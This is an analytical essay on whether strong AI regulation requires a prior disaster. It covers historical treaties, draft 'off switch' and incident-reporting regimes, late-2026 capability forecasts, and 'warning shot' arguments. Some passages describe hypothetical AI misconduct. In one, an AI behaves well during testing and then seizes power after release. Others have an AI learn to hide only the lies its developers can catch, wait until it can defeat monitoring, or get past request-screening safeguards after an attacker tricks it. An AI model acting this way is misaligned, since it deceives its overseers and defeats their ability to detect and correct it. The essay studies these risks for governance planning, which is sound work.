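Even if disasters often lead to rules, governments might be able to adopt the same rules without one. Wilkinson and colleagues write in the introduction to their Chatham House paper that international regimes "have rarely emerged from foresight alone". This is a weaker claim than that strong AI rules require a disaster, and the exceptions may show what it takes for governments to act early.

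People also remember disasters better than prevention. An agreement that prevents a disaster may leave no event to commemorate, so a list of famous rules probably overrepresents those that followed one.

### Agreements that came first

In December 1959, twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections anywhere at any time. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) explains that the United States led the talks partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would put nuclear weapons there, although none had arrived. The nearest thing to an earlier shock was a skirmish at Hope Bay in 1952. According to the encyclopedia entry *Antarctic Treaty System*, Argentine forces fired shots to warn off a British party, and Britain landed marines three days later.

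Most countries gave up little by agreeing to the Antarctic Treaty. Time's *Disarming the Penguins* pointed out that there were no military bases to remove and that neither superpower claimed any territory, and negotiators finished in seven weeks. The United States did give up the option of using nuclear explosions for scientific exploration, and *Cold Calculations*, a history of the nuclear ban, argues that no country opposed the ban more for that reason. The treaty only had to keep out forces that had not yet arrived, and Musto doubts that it would work as a model for the Arctic, where Russian and American submarines have patrolled for decades.

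The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 copied some of its text from the Antarctic Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons from orbit and military bases from the Moon, and 115 states had joined by June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The treaty followed a shock, so it is not an example of pure foresight. In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Porteous (2025) reports that the test damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and left radiation that endangered spacecraft for five years. The Cuban missile crisis followed that October, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* credits it with renewing the UN's interest in the subject.

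According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty*, the Soviet Union rejected similar proposals when it was about to launch the first satellite, but it reached an agreement with the United States in 1963. By then, neither government had much to lose by agreeing. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the Outer Space Treaty as closing off "unattractive avenues for military competition". Both governments wanted to keep missiles that would carry warheads through space on the way to a target, and the treaty did not restrict them.

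The ban on blinding lasers was a harder test, because the weapons were nearly ready. According to the Acronym Institute, they were close to large-scale production and could permanently blind a person from several kilometres away. American military lawyers had concluded that blinding soldiers on purpose was legal, and Human Rights Watch named the United States as one of the main opponents of a ban. But in October 1995, the United States joined 43 other countries in approving one. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy.

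Countries agreed to the laser ban without a disaster, though there had been at least one victim. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded an American soldier during the 1991 Gulf War, and that the Red Cross cited the case in its campaign. The ban also required armies to give up little. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, and exempts blinding as a side effect of other lasers. Stop Killer Robots (2014) explains that Sweden and other supporters accepted a narrow ban after the United States objected that armies needed lasers for tasks such as guiding weapons. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, noted that blinding lasers had limited military value and that states could still legally make them.

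Scientists provide the clearest example of restraint without earlier harm. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might spread and give people cancer. Leading researchers stopped their own experiments, and a committee of American scientists asked laboratories worldwide to pause the riskiest kinds. Universities and companies all complied, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). In 1975, about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the work with precautions that then became part of American guidelines. However, the pause was short, and the biotechnology industry, which might have objected, barely existed.

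In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes, in breach of Chinese rules. This real shock led to less agreement among biologists than a hypothetical danger had in the 1970s. Some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, but others thought it would not help, and neither the WHO nor the scientific academies that reported on the subject firmly recommended one.

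Governments and scientists acted early in these cases mostly because few people had yet built or come to depend on the technology. The ozone treaty did restrict products in wide use, but the largest producer expected to sell the substitutes. Strict limits on frontier AI would be far more expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, had already taken about four times as many. The drafters accept that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead.

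A ban on something no company sells yet, such as AI systems designed to copy themselves onto other people's computers, would be closer to the laser ban. Governments might adopt such a ban without a disaster, but it wouldn't restrict most of the AI race.

The early agreements also suggest that quite a small shock can be enough. If damage to eight satellites and the Cuban missile crisis were enough to change minds about weapons in orbit, strong rules for AI might require an alarming incident but not mass deaths.

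### Krueger's argument

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks people are comparing AI with the wrong cases. In *Warning shots* (August 2026), he argues that a disaster may be unnecessary because concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and because job losses could turn people against AI even if no system ever escaped control. He also thinks most people who seem not to care are misinformed or haven't been paying attention, and that smaller incidents and public campaigns can change this.

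Krueger's main argument is that AI differs from the past cases people use to predict how it will be regulated, such as ships and drugs. In those cases, politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating because their own lives were not clearly at risk, and some would have preferred to do nothing until public anger forced them. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and there may be no smaller disaster beforehand. Krueger expects leaders who realise this to take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

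*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people a chance to shut it down. It concludes that people should act on the warnings they already have.

If Krueger is right, the slow response to exploding steamboats is a poor guide to AI. But his argument gives leaders a reason to act only if they already believe that AI could kill them. A reader who commented on the essay doubted that logic would convince leaders of this, arguing that most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens. The reader thought that a vivid fictional scenario might be enough. Another essay called *Warning shots*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that policymakers are not planning for a world in which the AI companies' own predictions are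 even remotely possible.

Krueger's best historical example is nuclear weapons, because governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one. But they first used this understanding to build the bomb. Krueger writes that after the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both at least claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only on the details. Those details included who would disarm first and who could punish violations, and the disagreement was enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. A treaty on frontier AI would face much the same questions.

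Nuclear war was also easier to picture than an AI catastrophe. Vermeer notes that experts could describe realistic exchanges of hundreds or thousands of warheads, and that the public had seen what happened to Hiroshima. In 2024, he thought AI scenarios lacked this detail and that AI might never inspire the same fear.

Krueger could reply that a bomb normally stays under its owner's control, whereas an AI that escaped would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. A leader who believed this would see nothing to gain from building it first. Leaders therefore have a reason to race if they fear a rival's AI, but a reason to stop if they fear losing control of their own.

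Governments may fail to coordinate even if they understand the danger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among those who understand the stakes and want to cooperate. Similarly, governments could agree that some level of AI capability would be fatal but keep pursuing more capable AI because nobody knows what that level is.

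Krueger gives good reasons to doubt that a disaster is necessary, but does not show that foresight will be enough. The historical record better fits the weaker claim that governments seldom accept burdensome restraint until something has frightened them.

### Draft laws, treaties and triggers

People who disagree about whether a disaster is necessary can still agree on much of the preparation, because a finished bill can pass after a disaster and might pass before one.

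Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, which states would draft in calm times and adopt in a crisis. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. An American-led draft of the amendment was ready years before enough governments wanted it. Such a treaty for AI would have a fixed core of duties and separate modules for different crises, so that governments could use one module after a financial shock and another after an attack with an engineered virus. Existing bodies would enforce the treaty where possible.

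Chatham House suggests that states could agree on the wording first and postpone the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays. This would make drafting easier, but the draft might be much less ready than it looked, as were the disputed data security bills pending before the Equifax breach.

Draft rules for AI also go out of date. MIRI's draft treaty relies on measuring the computation used in training and locating the specialised chips that perform it. MIRI warns that new ways of building AI could make the treaty less effective, and expects models trained within its limits to become more capable as algorithms improve. Someone would therefore have to keep revising those limits even before any government adopted the treaty.

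Two of the same researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), propose in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that an "Off Switch" be built before anyone decides to use it. This would be the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI worldwide on demand. They think even people who see no need for a halt today should want to be able to order one. Two members of Congress introduced a related domestic bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

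A weak law can be useful preparation too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests asking, before a crisis, whether governments have already tried the policies they would turn to first and found them ineffective. If governments try mild AI rules now and the rules fail visibly, a disaster may lead straight to stronger ones, much as steamboat explosions led Congress to replace its weak 1838 law in 1852. But a weak law could let a government claim it has already dealt with the problem.

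Agreeing in advance on what will trigger a response also saves time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. A model would cross one red line if it made harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Developers test their models to see whether they cross these lines, so the response could begin before anybody was hurt. The framework is voluntary, however, and Zhang and colleagues think China's binding rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security.

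Mengesha proposes that a public authority write crisis scenarios and collect response plans from AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each organization would state what would trigger its response, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Comparing the plans could expose contradictions. In the January blackout, for example, the utility might be counting on the AI developer to keep the agent running during repairs, while the developer planned to switch it off everywhere. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they ignored their own triggers. Mengesha expects them to resist because fixed triggers would limit their freedom to decide later.

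### An incident regime, phase by phase

A government can only respond to events it hears about. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a US system for reporting and investigating dangerous events involving frontier AI, based partly on the rules for nuclear plants, aviation and high-risk biology. The system would cover only extreme threats, such as attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control.

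In the first phase, before releasing a model publicly, its developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by tests, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. The developer might claim that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training to exploit software flaws, and cite an experiment in which novices did no better with the model than without it. From then on, an incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on call can check what their company has claimed, though they may not know what could plausibly happen to a water plant.

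This definition would cover near misses, which people tend to count as successes. The developer would have to report the near miss on the power grid if it had claimed that the agent would not issue dangerous commands. Nuclear plants already report this way. In 2024, one told the NRC that part of its containment system had not been working for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

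The second phase begins when a developer discovers an incident. The developer must notify a government agency immediately, within 24 hours at the latest. The agency then coordinates the effort to contain the harm, such as by helping power companies restore supply or by speeding up vaccine production. Similar deadlines already apply to American laboratories, which have 24 hours to report an escaped organism, and to nuclear plants, which have between one and 24 hours, depending on how serious the event is.

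In the third phase, the agency finds out why the incident happened and orders improvements. It can demand documents, records of how people used the model, and some access to the model's inner workings. Its orders bind every developer with the same weakness, including those that had no incident.

Ortega works through an example in which an attacker tricks a model into helping to write convincing fake messages to employees of an electricity grid. This counts as an incident because the developer had claimed its safeguards would resist such tricks. Six hours after discovering it, the developer phones the agency, which warns the grid operators and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days after the report, the agency starts its investigation and finds that the attacker used a new method to get past the software that screens requests. The agency then makes developers test their models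 against similar methods before release, and tells those that had ignored this kind of attack to add it to their security cases.

The proposal has gaps, several of which Ortega acknowledges. Developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, because an event counts as an incident only if it contradicts a claim. He suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. He leaves open how the rules would apply to models that anyone can download. The proposal also covers only models the public can use, so it would miss an agent that escaped during a company's internal tests. In the near miss on the grid, the utility would know what had happened before the developer did, and Ortega notes that customers may need their own way to report.

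He also gives one agency the power both to investigate and to order changes, which the NRC has. In American aviation, one body investigates crashes and another makes the rules. An agency that does both should act faster, but it might be reluctant to conclude that its own earlier orders caused a failure.

The European Union, California and New York all adopted reporting rules for AI developers in 2025, without waiting for an AI disaster. Zhang and colleagues describe the EU's code of practice, which gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. These rules count against the view that nothing happens without a disaster. But they are not strong in the relevant sense, because a duty to report does not limit what a company may build.

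### Tools for international bodies

International organisations can prepare some responses without a new treaty. Chatham House gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies and could extend its existing crisis arrangements to a market crash that AI caused or made worse. The UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. States could also agree on red lines that would activate part of a protocol. For example, evidence of AI-assisted work on a biological weapon would start an exchange of threat reports.

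Chatham House suggests using the network of government AI safety institutes for technical help. The network could host rapid-response teams from allied countries, and some institutes already have agreements with the companies that make the models. At home, governments would have emergency powers to demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system. Defined triggers would activate these powers, and courts would supervise their use.

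The teams could also help establish what had happened. Chatham House recommends joint attribution, in which several governments investigate together and announce a shared conclusion, as Britain and the European Union did when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. This might convince allies, but it would do much less to persuade China. Chatham House also recommends direct back-channels between American and Chinese officials, which might be more useful in the first hours.

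A shared vocabulary would also help. Mengesha points out that the IAEA's standard scale for nuclear events lets governments understand each other in an emergency without arguing about terms. A scale for AI would be harder to write because a single event might involve a cyberattack, a laboratory and a model that had only partly escaped.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for a permanent international AI agency to do much of this work. It would support common standards for testing and incident reporting and help governments that lack their own experts, but it would not license every model. Under their proposal, willing countries could start it without the United States and China, though they consider both countries' participation indispensable in the long run. The agency could have staff, procedures and some experience by the time a disaster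 happened. But until the United States and China joined, it would have little authority over most of the companies whose models might cause one.

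## Whether a smaller AI disaster would come first and leave time to act

Draft laws and agreed triggers help only if a smaller AI disaster happens before the larger catastrophe and leaves enough time to use them. Regulators of older technologies could replace a weak law after the next accident, so they didn't have this worry.

### Why a smaller disaster could come first

Misuse is probably the most likely way for a smaller disaster to come first, because people can do serious harm with AI that is far too weak to threaten humanity, and attackers have no reason to wait until AI can take over the world. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in 2021 did not need advanced AI. A system that let many more people mount such attacks could cause a moderate disaster without being more capable than a good human hacker.

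Careless use could also cause a smaller disaster first. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, an essay named after a video-game player who famously charged into battle before his team was ready, argues that faulty AI could guarantee warning shots. Even if the best models stop making things up, cheap imitations probably won't, and even highly intelligent models may act foolishly, as intelligent people do. If thousands of utilities, banks and hospitals buy AI agents, some will buy badly tested ones. The agent in the January blackout could cause it by misreading a sensor, even without a hidden goal.

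An AI with goals its developers never intended might also try to seize power too early, while people could still stop it. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that waiting is risky for such a system, because its goals may change before it is strong enough to be sure of winning. Errors of judgement would also make early failures more common, because if many AI systems misjudge their chances, the first to act will tend to be those that overestimated them.

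### Why capable systems might not fail in public

Some people expect very little time between harmless AI and unstoppable AI. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that few levels of capability separate an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one too capable to fail at a takeover. Another replies that this may be true of taking over a country, but not of killing many people. That seems right, since a crude system could kill many people by cutting off their heating. But the second participant concedes that failed takeovers may be rare, and people would learn the most about loss of control from a failed takeover.

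In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, used "warning shot" in a narrower sense, for cases in which people catch and correct a fairly weak AI system that is seeking power its developers did not intend it to have. He expected some of these because weaker systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them. He also thought it better for warning shots to happen early, when the systems are easier to control and researchers and governments have more time to work out what the behaviour means.

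The earliest warnings leave the most time to act but may be the least informative. Carlsmith noted that the most worrying behaviour is for an AI to act well during tests while planning to seize power after release. An AI can do this only if it understands that people are testing it and that release will be different. False answers from a primitive chatbot are not evidence of such planning.

Carlsmith also expected warnings to become rarer as AI improved, whether or not developers had solved the problem. A more capable system can better predict what its developers want to see and which misbehaviour they would detect. If they penalise it for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can catch. They might then see fewer incidents and conclude that the earlier ones came from a stupidity that newer models no longer had. Even if AI improved gradually, the period of open misbehaviour could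 be short or might not happen at all, because an AI that understands why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid getting caught.

Good monitoring could have a similar effect. If a company stops nearly every clumsy attempt, a strategic AI has more reason to wait until it can defeat the monitoring. The company should still monitor its models, but a year without incidents would be weak evidence that they were safe.

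The harm from early failures may also be a poor guide to how much harm later ones could do. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

These arguments apply to AI systems that deliberately hide their goals, not to a terrorist who uses AI or a badly tested AI agent running a power grid. So a moderate disaster of some kind will quite possibly come before the larger catastrophe, but it is less likely to demonstrate loss of control.

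### The fire alarm argument

Governments would also need some idea of how much time they had left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would settle how much time remained before artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.

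Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In Yudkowsky's reading, each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else does, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

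Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017) that there would be signs of AGI's approach, but no event that would make people agree it was near. Even the people closest to an invention often cannot tell that it is near. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. People can also dismiss an impressive AI result by deciding that the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly concluded that a computer could play chess without general intelligence.

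The argument is about signs that AGI is close. A disaster is different because nobody could dispute an event like a ten-day power outage. But officials could still disagree about whether something much worse was one year or twenty years away, and those who preferred to wait could always find an expert who supported the longer estimate.

Yudkowsky also proposed a "law of continued failure", under which an institution careless enough to ignore an obvious danger will probably not become competent after the next shock. This is too strong as a general rule, since Congress eventually replaced its useless steamboat law with a much better one, and governments acted early on CFCs. Another good objection, from a reader of the essay, is that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Governments that rehearsed their response to an agreed trigger might act without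 a sign that convinced everyone.

### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The best recent evidence on how much time remains comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI itself.

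The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

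In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is more dramatic than it sounds. She treats a model's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

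Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much work (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic employees informally reported about twelve times. Cotra considers the figure very uncertain, but if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

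Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but disputes this conclusion. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields, and METR did not study the step from one to the other. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration. The objection is serious because AI research offers unusually quick feedback compared with much other work.

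Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

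Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's own forecast is in between. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and possibly in 2027.

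Fast progress is also hard to notice in time. In a separate review published on 5 November, METR judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were not catastrophically dangerous but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The public learned this nearly four months later, and only because Anthropic had given outsiders access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such measurements are getting harder to make.

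### A worked example

Suppose the ten-day blackout happens in January 2027. A response comes in time if the new rules take effect before AI can cause the larger catastrophe. The time to spare is the number of months from the blackout until AI has that capability, minus the number of months from the blackout until the rules take effect.

No one knows exactly what level of capability would be dangerous enough, so the forecasts above serve as a proxy. The fast assumption is December 2027, 11 months after the blackout, which Lifland and colleagues consider about as likely as not. The middle assumption is January 2030, 36 months after the blackout, and the slow one is January 2040, 156 months after it. The delays come from four of the more successful responses to past shocks.

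| If rules take as long as | Months to take effect | Fast (11 months) | Middle (36 months) | Slow (156 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US drug law after the 1937 elixir deaths | 8 | 3 months to spare | 28 to spare | 148 to spare |
| The nuclear test ban after the Cuban missile crisis | 12 | 1 month late | 24 to spare | 144 to spare |
| The US oil spill law after *Exxon Valdez* | 17 | 6 months late | 19 to spare | 139 to spare |
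| The ozone treaty after the discovery of the ozone hole | 44 | 33 months late | 8 months late | 112 to spare |

On the slow assumption, all four responses come in time, with enough to spare that governments could even pass a bad law, watch it fail and replace it. On the fast assumption, only the drug law comes in time, and its three-month margin would disappear if a new agency needed half a year to hire staff and write detailed rules. On the middle assumption, there is time for a national law but not for a treaty negotiated at the pace of the ozone talks.

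The table makes the regulatory response to disasters look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the many disasters that led to no strong rules. Some rules also take effect in stages, as the double-hull requirement for oil tankers did. And rules could be needed before the dangerous capability exists. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that is better than any human researcher, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. A rule that took effect after such a theft would bind only one of the countries that had the system.

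The date of the disaster matters as much as the speed of the response. If the dangerous capability arrives in December 2027, a law that takes 8 months would be in time only if the disaster happened by April 2027. For a law that takes 17 months, the cutoff was July 2026, which has already passed. Erdil's forecast leaves much more time. On his figures, there is about an 80 per cent chance that rules in force by the end of 2028 would come before AI that outdoes every human expert.

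A disaster could also change how fast AI develops. A blackout might shut down data centres or frighten investors, which would give governments more time to act. A severe epidemic might leave them less time, by overwhelming them while data centres kept running.

Governments can act much faster if they already have the legal power, as the American pipeline regulator did after the Colonial attack. People who believe the fast assumption therefore have good reason to want emergency powers over AI before any disaster. Carlsmith's more recent essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "building the brakes". He thinks political will could change dramatically as people see direct evidence of danger. He is more optimistic about national rules than international ones, but national rules alone may achieve little in a race.

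### Whether developers could learn from the failure

Even with time to act, developers might not know what to fix. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes this point by contrasting AI with spaceflight and aviation. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that pure oxygen and flammable materials had made it far worse. Six of NASA's seven later missions to land on the moon succeeded. Similarly, investigators study each plane crash in such detail that American aviation has fewer than one fatal accident per twenty million flight hours.

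The book argues that AI developers cannot do this because they grow their models through training rather than designing each part. When a model misbehaves, the company retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. The book compares developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is poisoning them.

The comparison is fair about the inside of the models, but an accident can also teach people about how they were deployed. After the blackout, engineers might never learn why the agent shut down the grid, but they could learn that it had permission to open every breaker at once, and could then remove that permission. This would make another blackout less likely, but it would do much less to protect anyone from a far more capable system that could get around such limits.

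People can also stop using a machine before they understand why it failed. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, long before investigators finished explaining it. An unexplained AI failure could justify a halt in the same way, and arguably a longer one, since nobody could show that the next model was free of the fault. The book calls for an end to frontier development in any case. It accepts that politicians might use a minor disaster, caused by a much weaker AI, to ban superintelligence if people in government had prepared for it.

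Deciding when such a halt should end is harder. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again after about 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software and the regulators had approved new pilot training. After an AI failure that no one could explain, regulators might have no repair to inspect. Carlsmith proposes that developers continue safety research during a halt and meet a set standard before each further step. Without that standard, companies would be pressing to restart while the government had no agreed way to tell whether restarting was safe.

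## Whether people would read the event as a warning about AI

Even if a smaller disaster came early enough, people might learn nothing from it about the larger danger. They would see it as a warning only if they believed both that AI caused the harm and that AI could later do something much worse. After a blackout on a grid run by an AI agent, for example, people might blame the agent but conclude only that the utility needed a better one.

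People can also agree that an event is alarming and disagree about what it warns of. Most Americans were frightened when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. They had already heard about the Soviet hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile test that August, but they understood what those facts meant together only after the satellite launch. They concluded that their country had fallen behind, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled. The same fear of nuclear rockets could instead have led them to demand limits on rockets.

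### Why an event does not explain itself

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern argues that the usual idea of a warning shot is circular. People who doubt that AI will deceive anyone or spread by itself say they will worry once a warning shot shows that it can. But they seldom say what would count as one, so the term just means whatever would convince them.

Gwern's example is Sydney, the Bing persona whose threats were funny because everyone knew the chatbot couldn't carry them out, just as it can be funny when a small child threatens to kill someone. Adults can laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI systems that will become far more capable.

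Gwern is writing about events that did no harm, and the argument is weaker for a moderate disaster, since nobody would laugh at a ten-day blackout. But people could still decide that the fault was minor and that the developer had fixed it.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar argument about a disaster with many deaths. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Some of those who accept the truth argue about whether hospitals should have kept the patients alive at all.

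Elmore thinks people recognise an event as a warning only if it fits a picture of the danger they already have. She knew the debates in linguistics about whether a machine could ever master language, so when she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she had left her job to campaign for a pause in AI development. Millions of other people used ChatGPT without reaching that conclusion. She recommends teaching people a general picture of the danger, because those who have learned one specific scenario may not recognise a different one.

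Elmore's argument seems too strong when applied to the belief that AI caused the harm. Steamboat passengers could fear boilers after an explosion without understanding how they worked, because the next explosion would be much like the last. The argument is more convincing when applied to the belief that worse could follow, because the larger catastrophe might look nothing like the smaller disaster, and people would need some account of how the same technology could cause both.

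### Eight criteria for an effective warning

In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to frontier development proposed eight criteria that an event would have to meet to bring about effective action:

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent the larger catastrophe.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
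- Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, so that society experiences a single moment.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what the audience thought plausible.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Producing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keener on it.
- With a response available: advocates in good positions have a well-formed policy ready.

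The researchers set the last criterion aside when they compare events, because it depends on what advocates have done beforehand.

The researchers arrived at these criteria by reasoning and did not test them on past disasters. Some disasters led to laws without meeting every criterion. Steamboat explosions no longer surprised anybody by 1852, and thalidomide harmed babies over several years. Failing one criterion therefore probably makes a response less likely without ruling it out, as the researchers accept for suddenness.

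The need for surprise is compatible with Elmore's view that people must already have a picture of the danger, as long as they understand how AI could do great harm but do not expect that harm soon. Elmore was in that position when she first saw ChatGPT.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

The researchers think it fairly plausible that someone will create a pandemic with AI's help. AI has already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and nobody can reliably safeguard models that anyone can download. They are less sure that the pandemic would be timely, because it could overwhelm governments without slowing AI development much.

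They think a pandemic would obviously be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but the last two are debatable. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, and each country may at first see it as someone else's problem. After COVID-19, another pandemic would also be less surprising in itself. People would be surprised that somebody had made it with AI, but only once they found that out.

The first major problem the researchers see is attribution. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, and nobody has settled where the 1918 flu began. Even if investigators proved that somebody had engineered a virus, they would still have to show that AI had made a real difference, and the virus might carry no sign of AI's role.

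The best evidence of AI's role in an attack would be the attacker's conversations with a model. But a company may keep only the conversations its software flags as dangerous, and software that failed to block the attacker may also have failed to flag the attacker's conversations. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors. A company that found the conversations might prefer to hide them.

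These are serious obstacles for investigators, but the researchers' criterion concerns what people believe. Many people formed firm opinions about the origin of COVID-19 without waiting for proof, and they could do the same about AI's role in a pandemic. Police might also find chat records on the attacker's laptop, though perhaps not soon. The FBI took until 2008 to announce who it believed had mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. A pandemic could therefore meet the criterion, but people's belief that AI was involved would either rest on rumour or come years later.

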